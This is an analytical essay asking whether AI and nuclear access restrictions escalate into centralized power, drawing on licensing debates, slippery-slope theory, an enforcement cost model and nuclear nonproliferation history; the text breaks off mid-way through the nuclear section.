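# Do safety strategies based on restricting access lead to centralized power?

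## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Governments and companies often manage a dangerous technology by limiting who can get it. Inspectors track enriched uranium, laboratories keep lethal viruses behind locked doors, and some AI companies let customers use their strongest models online without giving them a copy. Critics argue that people find ways around such limits, the authorities tighten them, and this repeats until a few officials or firms decide who may use the technology at all. If the critics are right, this kind of safety policy centralizes power even when nobody involved wants it to.

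In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb, and the level of enrichment required, kept falling. At first, inspectors would only have to watch large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. Toner thinks AI is developing this way, though nuclear technology did not. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

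Inspectors who watch every landowner are intrusive, but the landowners still have their land. A further step is needed before inspection leads to centralized power.

### Restriction and its alternative

An access restriction is a rule or practice that limits who may have, make or use a technology, to prevent harm. A patent also limits who may make a thing, but it doesn't count as an access restriction here because its purpose is to reward the inventor. Both states and companies can restrict access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes how an AI developer can keep a model on its own servers, vet the users, monitor what they do and cut off those who break the rules.

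A containment strategy is a safety strategy that works mainly by restricting access. In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman and Bhaskar use "containment" more broadly, to mean any ability to monitor, curb or shut down a technology. Writers on AI usually call restricting access "nonproliferation". In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan oppose nonproliferation, in which they include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models.

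Open weights are the trained parameters of an AI model, published so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that nobody can contain them after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the most capable, or "frontier", models.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states contain AI by treating advanced chips like enriched uranium, guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft, and requiring safeguards in the models themselves. They also reject a single project with a monopoly over advanced AI, arguing that rivals would sabotage it before they accepted its dominance. So people who propose containment do not always want the centralized power that critics predict,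 and the dispute is over whether they could avoid it.

Circumvention is any way of getting the restricted thing despite the rule, including smuggling, independent invention, substitutes and cheaper methods. Many of these are legal. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman saw the rise of osteopathy and chiropractic as partly a way around licensing, which kept people out of the medical profession. Osteopaths and chiropractors then began getting licences of their own and shutting others out. For AI, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) lists five routes around controls on computing power: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralized processes and open weights. A small model can avoid the controls without breaking any rule if it falls below the threshold.

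The main alternative to restriction is resilience, which means measures that reduce the damage from misuse without limiting who has the technology. When worms began to spread across the internet, the response was not to ration computers. Software makers paid people to report flaws, hardened browsers and operating systems, and got better at patching, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

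In practice the two approaches mix. Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, counts screening DNA orders as resilience, but a supplier that refuses to sell a dangerous sequence is also restricting access, only to the material rather than the AI model. Toner also accepts short delays in the spread of new AI capabilities as an "adaptation buffer" that gives defenders time to prepare. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) defends limits on capabilities as necessary against certain misuses, but concedes that they are often a blunt tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, so resilience is still far from a proven substitute for restricting access.

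No restriction stops everyone, so a lot depends on leak tolerance, which is how much circumvention the controllers will accept before they tighten the rule. Some people drive without a licence, and police do not close the roads because of it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are near the other extreme on the risk of humans losing control of an AI system. They think one such event could be catastrophic, and they want the accepted risk to stay near three in a million, the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set for the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Resilience can raise leak tolerance. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the same model release can be acceptable in one society and too dangerous in another, depending on how much harm each can absorb.

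### A scale of control

Technologies as different as uranium and software need a common measure. Six levels are enough.

| Level | Rule | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Free access | Riding a bicycle |
| 1 | Notice or registration | Owning a car, which the owner must enter in a register |
| 2 | Certification to published standards | Driving a car, which anyone may do after passing the test |
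| 3 | Discretionary licence | Selling alcohol in a town where the licensing board can turn down a qualified applicant |
| 4 | Closed group of holders | Running a taxi in a city that has stopped issuing permits |
| 5 | Single holder | Striking coins, which only the national mint may do |

The difference between levels 2 and 3 is easy to miss because people commonly use "licence" for both. At level 3, unlike level 2, an official can refuse access to an applicant who meets the standard.

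Friedman used a similar three-step scale (registration, certification, licensing), but the terms do not match the ones used here. Certification in Friedman's sense keeps nobody out. In most American states of the time, anyone could work as an accountant, but only those who had passed an exam could call themselves certified public accountants. Certification therefore counts as free access on the scale above, while Friedman's licensing covers both level 2 and level 3.

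Centralization means fewer independent holders of a technology, or fewer independent bodies deciding who may hold it. Restricted access can still leave many holders. Driving requires a licence, for example, and hundreds of millions of people have one. But if an official grants licences at discretion and only three firms have one, the result is close to a cartel. Occupational licensing falls between these cases. According to Lehigh University, the share of American workers who needed a licence rose from about 5% in Friedman's day to about 30% by 2018. This was a large increase in restriction, yet it produced tens of millions of licence holders. Friedman called the result a monopoly, but he meant one shared by a whole profession.

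The part about who decides covers cases in which many people use a technology but one body can take it away. For example, millions of people may use an AI model through one company's website while the company alone sets the terms. Shevlane separates the freedom to use a technology from the power to set rules for its use. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives users that freedom but no say over any common rules. A government or an independent body could make decisions about access instead of the developer, which is why Shevlane thinks restricted access need not centralize power in technology companies. That seems right, but if one national regulator replaces several companies, fewer bodies make the decisions.

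Level 4 of the scale is defined as a closed group of holders, and level 5 as a single holder. At lower levels, a stricter rule does not by itself show that there are fewer holders, so the two claims need separate evidence.

### Three claims in one

Someone who warns that restrictions escalate may mean that the rules get stricter, that fewer people or organizations have access, or that demands for either change increase. Each of these can happen without the others.

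More people and organisations can come to hold a technology after its rules become stricter, as happened with small drones. Kapoor and Narayanan note in *AI as Normal Technology* that the numbers of registered drones and certified pilots rose rapidly after the US Federal Aviation Administration regulated small drones in 2016. Part of that rise is an artefact of registration being new. They also report that drone uses grew across industries, which is better evidence that clear rules helped the field expand.

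The number of holders can also fall without any rule. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns that a handful of companies are coming to decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier of AI. Yet cost explains much of this concentration. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and computing power on that scale is scarce. Those barriers would remain even without safety rules.

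As an example of demands for restriction, Kapoor and Narayanan recall a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, but the version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. For AI, Kapoor and Narayanan expect that if advocates of restriction cannot name a limit to what they want, their calls for more government power will "keep escalating as capabilities advance". Because this forecast is also about demands, it could come true even if no new rules are adopted.

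### What "structural" adds

The link between restriction and centralized power is structural if restricting access itself leads to centralization. This happens when people get around a rule and weaken it, so controllers who want the rule to work have to tighten it. Other officials with the same aim would end up doing the same. The link is not structural when centralization has another cause, such as a war that puts a technology under military command, an ambitious official who uses a leak as a pretext, or a firm that lobbies for rules its rivals cannot meet.

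Lobbying is the hardest of these to separate out, because it can produce the same escalation in restrictions. Friedman argued that registration tends to lead to certification and certification to licensing, and that a producer monopoly almost inevitably follows. This can happen without anyone evading the rules, because the members of a trade care a great deal about its rules and their customers care very little, so the trade gets its way. Lobbying is also a structural cause in the ordinary sense, since it doesn't require bad intent, but it is evidence for a different theory and suggests different remedies, such as keeping the industry off the licensing board. Friedman doubted that procedural fixes of this sort would be enough.

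The critics' argument also assumes that governments will try to keep restrictions effective as AI becomes more accessible. Kapoor and Narayanan write in *AI as Normal Technology* that this would require "increasingly draconian measures", but a government may decide that effective restrictions don't justify such measures.

### What would count for and against

After people circumvent a restriction, its controllers can escalate to a higher level of control, retreat to a lower level because the restriction no longer works or costs too much, or tolerate the circumvention. An intermediate regime is a control that stays at levels 1 to 3 for decades although some circumvention continues.

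A case supports the structural claim if the control moved up after circumvention, circumvention explains the move better than war or lobbying, and fewer independent holders or decision-makers remained afterwards. If the rules tightened but the number of holders stayed the same or grew, the case supports only the claim about stricter rules. A technology that began under a monopoly cannot be evidence of a drift towards monopoly.

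Intermediate regimes are the clearest evidence against the claim. Cases of retreat are harder to interpret. A restriction that collapses leaves no one with lasting central control, but critics can reply that it also failed to keep anyone safe, and that the only real choice was between collapse and a crackdown. A single long-lived intermediate regime, with real leaks and a real safety benefit, would show that there are sometimes other options. It has to be long-lived because someone who expects escalation could say of a newer regime that the crackdown is still to come. Controls on advanced AI are only a few years old, so none of them can count as an intermediate regime yet.

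Seven cases can test the claim: nuclear technology, cryptography, radio and telephones, dangerous pathogens, AI chips, limits on AI training and open weights, and the release of AI models in the United States in 2026. The older ones have run long enough to have outcomes. The cases also differ in whether they have a chokepoint, a scarce input or small group of suppliers that lets someone control access. The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, arranges technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons need large plants and special materials that inspectors can find. Biological weapons leave fainter traces, though DNA suppliers can check orders. Koonin ranks AI as the hardest to detect, since anyone can copy a file of weights in seconds. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree about the inputs, and see the few companies able to make advanced chips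 as the kind of chokepoint that Koonin finds missing.

A handful of chosen cases can refute a claim that something always or never happens, but cannot show how often it happens. Even if half of these controls had escalated, that would not mean the next one had a 50% chance of escalating. Restrictions that caused a public fight are easier to find than those that worked quietly or were forgotten, so the selection probably overrepresents conflict. The cases are also not independent, because the US government plays a leading role in most of them and advocates of AI controls openly copy from nuclear ones.

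The past may also be a poor guide to AI. Koonin thinks the nuclear comparison fails on verification, where it matters most. Kapoor and Narayanan see no useful reference class for estimating AI risk, although they rely on the history of encryption when they argue against restricting AI. Toner's uranium example shows how a precedent could mislead. If a control holds for fifty years because the technology stays expensive, that is weak evidence that a similar control would hold for a technology that gets cheaper every year.

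## The argument that restrictions escalate

In 2023 OpenAI and others proposed that companies should need a licence to build the most powerful AI models. Critics answered that licensing would lead to tighter restrictions. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on a guarantee has to keep people away from the model itself and let them use only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT. People without access then have a strong reason to get the full model. They can bribe or blackmail an employee, steal the file, or train their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. They can also pool gaming computers over the internet to train one. To stop all of this, a government would have to monitor personal computers as well as data centres,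 while a licensing board decided who could build the most powerful technology in the world.

Kapoor and Narayanan reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. A malicious developer can ignore a licensing rule, so regulators would have to monitor the data centres where training happens. As training gets cheaper, the monitoring has to cover ever smaller users, as in Toner's uranium example. Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensing to gain a few years' delay at most, and to leave a handful of companies in control of the field.

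Economists and lawyers had made the same kind of argument about milk prices and marijuana long before. It has four premises:

1. Circumvention gets cheaper with time.
2. Controllers answer leaks by tightening the rules.
3. Tighter control means fewer holders and a stronger controller.
4. The steps are hard to reverse.

A restriction leads to lasting centralized power by this route only if all four are true of it.

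### Cheaper circumvention

There is good evidence that AI costs are falling. Kapoor and Narayanan report that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. Howard points out that copying a stolen model costs nothing.

But enforcement gets cheaper too. Cameras, data storage and software that can interpret footage all cost much less than they did twenty years ago. The premise holds only if evasion gets cheaper faster than detection does, and whether it does depends on the technology. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler noted that some trades are almost impossible to close to newcomers. Nobody could enforce a limit on the number of domestic servants, and bus companies cannot stop neighbours from sharing a car. But an airline needs aircraft and airports, and it cannot fly its passengers in secret. Where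 a technology depends on such a chokepoint, circumvention may stay expensive for decades.

Costs also fall only for a fixed level of capability, while the newest AI models cost more than ever. A controller who cares only about the newest models can therefore keep raising the threshold for restrictions and leave small users alone, but this lets everything below the threshold spread.

### Why controllers tighten

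The best-known account of controls that lead to more controls comes from the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1950), in *Middle-of-the-Road Policy Leads to Socialism Part 1*, a lecture to the University Club of New York. In his example, reprinted in Mises Wire's *How Price Controls Lead to Socialism*, a government caps the price of milk so that poor families can buy more of it. The farmers with the highest costs now lose money on milk, so they switch to butter, cheese or meat, and the supply of milk falls. In the version printed in the Mises Institute's *The Mises Reader Unabridged*, officials could learn from this that price control is futile. If they don't, they add further controls, for example on the prices of what farmers buy, and the same problem arises among the farmers' suppliers. Mises thought that a government that kept adding controls would end up running the whole economy.

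Ikeda (2016), in *The Misesian Paradox*, concedes that Mises never fully explained why officials keep adding controls after earlier ones fail. Ikeda's own explanation, from *Dynamics of the Mixed Economy* (1997), is that officials can't see what went wrong. A shortage may appear far from the rule that caused it. Each new control also distorts prices, which are the main source of information about what is scarce, so the next mistake is harder to trace. Because officials don't see that their own rules caused the problem, they blame something else and pass another rule.

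This explanation fits price controls better than it fits access restrictions. When someone smuggles a banned chip or publishes a secret formula, the controllers usually know that people are getting around the rule, and they can choose whether to tighten it.

Mises's argument also fits poorly with history, since mixed economies have lasted for generations. Ikeda's "Misesian Paradox" is the puzzle of how an unworkable system survives. Ikeda's solution is that governments go through cycles of intervention, crisis and withdrawal, so the country endures although each set of policies fails. Ikeda asks whether this makes the theory impossible to refute. It nearly does, because either further intervention or a withdrawal would count as evidence for the theory.

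Three scholars replied to Ikeda. The philosopher Jeremy Shearmur asked whether any country had ever followed Mises's path, and expected that a country that started down it would soon turn back to keep its economy working. The economic historian Robert Higgs accepted Mises's logic but argued that in practice, when one set of interventions fails, voters and officials replace it with another, because hardly anyone wants full socialism or a completely free market. The economist Christopher Coyne pointed to the sharing economy, which made taxi permits increasingly irrelevant although they remained legally in force. Some places responded to such businesses with new regulations and others tolerated them, which is hard to explain if leaks force controllers to tighten restrictions.

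The law professor Eugene Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, worked out when a leak will lead to a crackdown. Volokh imagines that marijuana is legal and that voters can keep it legal, ban it but enforce the ban leniently, or ban it and enforce the ban strictly. Any change needs 55% of the vote. The voters rank the options like this:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
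|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Legal | Lenient ban | Strict ban |
| 20% | Legal | Strict ban | Lenient ban |
| 20% | Lenient ban | Legal | Strict ban |
| 10% | Lenient ban | Strict ban | Legal |
| 10% | Strict ban | Legal | Lenient ban |
| 30% | Strict ban | Lenient ban | Legal |

A proposal to go straight from legal marijuana to a strict ban gets 50% of the vote and fails, but a lenient ban gets 60% and passes. Once the lenient ban is law, a strict ban also gets 60%, because the 20% who would rather have no ban, but think a law people openly flout is worse than a strict one, now support it. The moderates who voted for the lenient ban end up with the outcome they like least, even though nobody has changed their mind about marijuana.

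If that group ranked the lenient ban second instead of last, the strict ban would get only 40% and the lenient one would survive. Volokh therefore thinks slippery slopes are unlikely when voters are rational and well informed and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. They become likely when enough people find the middle position worse than either extreme. In the AI case, these would be people who oppose licences for AI developers but would rather see them enforced harshly than widely ignored. Nobody in the debate over AI licensing seems to have measured how many such people there are.

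Volokh once overlooked a slope of this kind in an article supporting cameras that photograph drivers who run red lights. Readers pointed out that drivers could hide their identity with floppy hats and sunglasses. That would create pressure to fine the car's owner, whoever was driving. Volokh didn't mind that outcome, but suggested that people who did could support the cameras in exchange for a clause ruling it out. A later legislature could repeal the clause, though it would lose some political support by doing so.

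Rules can also tighten when nobody is evading them. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a case in Princeton, New Jersey, where the health commission wanted to keep minors away from cigarette machines. In 1993 a commission official denied that this was a slippery slope to a ban on smoking in public places, but the commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns. The account gives no sign that teenagers getting around the machine rule contributed to the later ban.

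Some advocates of control set limits on how far they would go. Howard quotes Yo Shavit, an AI policy researcher who has studied ways to monitor AI chips, as saying that policing people's use of their own computers is ethically unacceptable. Howard replies that the controls would not work without such policing. Both could be right, in which case those imposing the controls would have to tolerate leaks or abandon the effort.

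### How much enforcement is worth paying for

The standard economic approach to that choice is to minimize the total of the harm from crime and the cost of enforcement. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Gary Becker (1974) asked how many offences a society should permit. Because police, courts and prisons cost money, he concluded that the best policy leaves some crimes unpunished. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds that a government could identify almost every speeding driver if it had enough police officers, but it doesn't because they would cost too much.

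A simple model illustrates what Becker's and Stigler's idea implies when circumvention gets easier. The model is not taken from either of them, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a technology does 100 units of harm if nobody controls it, and that a controller who puts in effort *x*, measured in the same units, reduces the harm to 100*e*^(−*bx*). The number *b* measures how well enforcement works, so it falls as circumvention gets easier. The first unit of effort removes 63% of the harm at *b* = 1, but only 1% at *b* = 0.01.

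One kind of controller minimizes harm plus effort, so it adds effort until one more unit prevents exactly one unit of harm, which happens at *x* = ln(100*b*)/*b*. If even the first unit of effort prevents no more than one unit of harm, it makes no effort. A second, stricter controller must hold harm to 1 however much effort that takes, so it needs *x* = 4.6/*b*.

| How well enforcement works (*b*) | Effort that minimizes total cost | Harm that remains | Effort needed to hold harm to 1 |
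|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 23 | 10 | 46 |
| 0.02 | 35 | 50 | 230 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 460 |

The two controllers start out identical. As circumvention gets easier, the cost-minimizer at first works harder, much as the critics predict, but also accepts more harm. Its effort peaks at about 37, when *b* is about 0.027, and then falls to zero. The strict controller keeps escalating, even though its effort exceeds the harm it prevents once *b* falls below about 0.047. Endless escalation therefore requires a very low leak tolerance, and a controller who weighs costs against benefits will eventually give up.

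"Eventually" can be a long time if the stakes are high. With 10,000 units of uncontrolled harm instead of 100, the cost-minimizer would still be escalating at *b* = 0.01, with an effort of 460, and would not give up until *b* fell to 0.0001. In this model the peak effort is always about 37% of the uncontrolled harm. Someone who expects a catastrophe can thus support very intrusive controls on ordinary cost-benefit grounds. (Resilience works the other way: it lowers the harm, so the controller gives up sooner.)

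If evaders become harder to catch, the controller can raise the penalty instead of hiring more inspectors. Stigler's first approximation is that an offender weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine deters about as much as a certain fine of $100. But this has limits, because if the penalty for a minor assault is death, an attacker faces no greater penalty for murder.

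Real agencies may also fail to scale back when the model's cost-minimizer would. Stigler complained that enforcement agencies do not fully count the costs they impose on the people they regulate, and that they ask for larger budgets with no criterion for how much enforcement is enough. In fiscal 1966, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission inspected 12,625 plants to check the labels on furs and textiles and settled 213 cases, at a cost of $1,272,000 plus overhead. It had no way to show whether half or twice as many inspections would have been better. An agency like that can grow for years after its work has stopped being worthwhile, unless someone else cuts its budget.

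The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a world in which a leak of instructions would be disastrous, because anyone could use them to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. The economist Robin Hanson quotes this thought experiment in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", published in 2019, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a commentary on the idea, stresses that Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. The case for surveillance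 therefore depends on whether it is. Hanson was sceptical that technology is heading this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

Bostrom and critics of AI licensing such as Howard agree that if a dangerous technology becomes easy to make, complete control requires watching nearly everyone. Bostrom thinks this could justify the surveillance, while Howard sees it as a reason not to start restricting access. In Bostrom's thought experiment, where bombs can be made from materials such as glass and batteries, people would presumably keep these materials, since no society could do without them. But decisions would be centralized in a global authority able to overrule national governments.

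Howard's own argument depends on the same strict standard. He starts from the claim that only a ban on direct access can *ensure* that nobody misuses a model, and he illustrates what full compliance would take with the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for airstrikes on unauthorized data centres. A regulator who wanted to make misuse rarer, or to delay it by two years, would need much weaker measures. Kapoor and Narayanan say licensing might delay misuse by a few years. If it did, and regulators then dropped it as unworkable, restrictions would ease rather than escalate.

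### From enforcement to centralization

In the model, effort means only money and trouble. It centralizes a technology only if stricter enforcement leaves fewer people or organizations holding the technology or making decisions about it. Two mechanisms could have that effect without anyone intending it.

One is the cost of compliance, much of which is the same for a small firm as for a large one if every AI developer must run the same tests, keep the same records and guard its model in the same way. Suppose it comes to $20 million a year. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half for one that brings in $40 million. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) gives two real cases from the work of the economist Sam Peltzman. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a new medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones,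 and the rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis led many smaller American banks to leave the business. Each time a regulator responds to circumvention by adding a requirement, a firm must be larger to afford to stay in the market.

The other mechanism is the cost of oversight. With $100 million a year, an inspectorate can spend $1 million on each of 100 laboratories or $20 million on each of five. If leaks convince the inspectors that they need to look much more closely at each laboratory, and their budget doesn't grow, they have a reason to prefer five. They can keep the number down without closing any laboratories by no longer approving new ones.

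Stigler's 1971 article reports that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an airline in the United States, had not allowed a single new long-distance carrier to start up since the board was created in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies also fell steadily, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications for new certificates arrived every year. On the scale of control, airlines were formally subject to a discretionary licence (level 3), but the board's repeated refusals turned them into a closed group of holders (level 4) without any new law.

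These cases are evidence that discretionary licences can centralize an industry, but not that circumvention makes them do so. Airlines weren't flying without certificates. Stigler's explanation is that every industry with enough political power will try to use the state to keep out newcomers. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited truckloads to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Protecting roads doesn't explain the difference, because a load does the same damage to a road however many stations the truck serves.

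Stigler's most famous claim is that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and regulators run it mainly for the industries' benefit. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists this claim first among his article's weaknesses, as an overclaim. Some of Stigler's own evidence is mixed. States with better roads had looser truck weight limits, which is what officials who cared about the roads would have chosen. Politics can also favour small firms. When the government handed out quotas for imported oil in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. A legislature that wants to keep small AI developers in business could exempt them from the most expensive requirements, though it would then have to tolerate more leaks from them.

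Howard thinks an AI licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world, and that people who crave power would try to join it or the few licensed companies. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that concentration can also make AI less safe, because a single security flaw can expose thousands of applications if they all run on one company's model. A controller who tightens rules for the sake of safety may therefore bring back part of the harm those rules prevent by concentrating the industry.

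### Reversing a restriction

Howard warned that the effects of AI licensing might be impossible to undo. The main historical theory behind such warnings comes from Higgs, whose 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* describes a ratchet. A war or depression makes the American government grow suddenly, and when the crisis ends the government shrinks only partway back. Higgs writes in Econlib's *Government Growth* that much of the wartime expansion went away, but some powers remained in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for instance, date from the Second World War.

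Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, looked for the pattern in US federal spending since 1800. Spending appeared to ratchet up after the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After adjusting for war-related spending and for the tendency of each year's budget to resemble the last, Holcombe could clearly identify only two ratchets, from the First World War and the Depression. In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs objects to such tests, saying that economists have misread the theory as a claim only about spending. His objection is fair, and it matters for access restrictions, which can be severe and still cost the government very little. But it also means that budget figures can't confirm a ratchet in access restrictions, and that testing for one requires tracking particular powers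 to see which survived.

Higgs's ratchet also starts with a crisis, not with circumvention, so it could explain why a strict control stays in place but not why leaks would produce one. In Volokh's example, the strict ban stays in place for a different reason. Changing the law takes 55% of the vote, and once voters have adopted the strict ban, only 50% support making marijuana legal again and 40% support returning to the lenient ban. The same 55% requirement had blocked a strict ban at the outset.

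Licence holders are another obstacle, since they profit from the restriction and will fight to keep it. Even so, Stigler's two main examples did not last. Congress opened the airlines to new competitors in 1978 and loosened the trucking controls in 1980, within ten years of his article. Both sets of controls had lasted about forty years, so they were hard to reverse, but they do not support Howard's stronger fear that such controls could be permanent.

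## Nuclear technology: from a proposed world monopoly to supplier rules

In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and in March 1946 the first detailed American plan for international control proposed a world monopoly over the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The rules that governments later adopted were much looser. Critics of access restrictions expect the opposite order, with monopoly coming after years of leaks and crackdowns.

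### The plan of 1946

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the plan. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, and one member, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) begins with the idea most people had at the time, that nations would promise not to build atomic weapons and inspectors would check that they kept their word. After seven weeks of study, the consultants unanimously rejected this idea.

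The main difficulty in controlling nuclear technology was that peaceful and military programmes use much the same materials and plants. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Enrichment raises that share, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it further for weapons. Reactors also turn some of their uranium into plutonium, which can be used in bombs too. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every stage from the mine onwards for signs that legal work was being diverted to weapons.

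Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the type then running at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters, and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues doubted that able engineers would want such a dreary job. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and it could not look for factories that used principles it did not know about. Each country would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

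The consultants proposed to make cheating obvious by giving an international Atomic Development Authority ownership of all uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. If anyone else opened a uranium mine, that alone would be a violation, so inspectors would no longer have to work out what the uranium was for.

This is level 5 on the scale of control, a single holder, but only for the dangerous activities. Nations and companies could run research reactors and some power stations under licence (level 3), using fuel leased from the authority in a form unsuitable for bombs. The consultants expected the authority's own plants to produce about half of all nuclear power. They wanted to limit its other functions and to spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the plants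 on its own soil.

The consultants also wrote that if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, protection against its misuse would be vastly more difficult. Toner's thought experiment about bombs made from ordinary soil is almost the same scenario. In reality, uranium was a chokepoint. The consultants were less sure about enrichment. The Oak Ridge plants were enormous and used huge amounts of power, and they thought enrichment would probably always require this, but it was "not a law of nature".

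The consultants' reasoning is close to the critics' argument, except that the consultants favoured the conclusion. They thought that countries would evade partial controls and that only ownership would work. But they were anticipating evasion, since no international nuclear rules yet existed. The plan is therefore an example of a demand for monopoly, not of a control that escalated.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. The Baruch Plan added punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed that countries ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first, and work out controls afterwards. Under the American plan the United States would keep its bombs during the transition, and the consultants had left open when it would stop making more. The Soviet government was also working on its own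 bomb and had little reason to trust an authority in a United Nations where America's friends had a majority. It blocked the plan and tested its first bomb in 1949.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, as the consultants' study became known, accepted that the American monopoly would "inevitably disappear". The disagreement was over what should replace it. A national government can close a laboratory over its owner's objections, but in 1946 nobody could impose a world monopoly on the Soviet Union without a war.

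### Sharing the technology and closing the list

By the end of 1953 Britain had the bomb too, and the United States responded by loosening its controls. Through the Atoms for Peace programme, President Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries help with nuclear energy if they used it only for peaceful purposes. He also wanted the nuclear powers to hand over some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 but never became the large fuel bank originally proposed. It promoted nuclear energy and inspected particular reactors and materials when a supplier had made inspection a condition of the sale.

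An exporting government could refuse to sell, so this was formally level 3, but in practice a country that disliked one supplier's conditions could try another. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that this competition was one of the main routes to the bomb. Sellers who insisted on strict conditions risked losing contracts to less strict sellers. Until 1974, little stopped countries from selling even enrichment plants or the reprocessing plants that extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

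France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. The United States and the Soviet Union then negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognizes as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a device before 1967. These five promise not to help others get the bomb, and the other members promise not to accept such help, according to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2010). The other members also submit all their nuclear material to IAEA inspection. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

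The treaty created a closed group of bomb holders (level 4). This is the best nuclear evidence for the critics, since the group closed after new countries had joined it. Still, it had five members instead of the original one, and countries that stayed outside the treaty could ignore it. Israel, which never signed, had probably built its first bomb before the treaty opened for signature.

For civilian technology, the treaty was much closer to level 1. A member could enrich uranium as long as it declared the material and let inspectors measure it. Barnard and colleagues had called this arrangement, in which nations control dangerous plants and inspectors check them, hopeless.

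### Three leaks and three responses

In 1974 India, which had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and India called the test a peaceful explosion. The next year seven supplier countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American officials wanted the suppliers to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. France and West Germany, which had agreed to sell such plants to Pakistan and Brazil, resisted. In its 1978 guidelines, the group asked only for "restraint" in these sales. Until 1992, its members did not generally require buyers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities.

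Even so, this did tighten the rules. A supplier could now refuse enrichment technology to a treaty member that had broken no rule, which is level 3 both on paper and in practice. Gheorghe finds that sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply, and that most later deals were for reactors under inspection. Another study of the exporters' quarrels in those years, *Nuclear proliferation. II. Monopoly or cartel*, argues that monopoly had never been an option, even for the United States.

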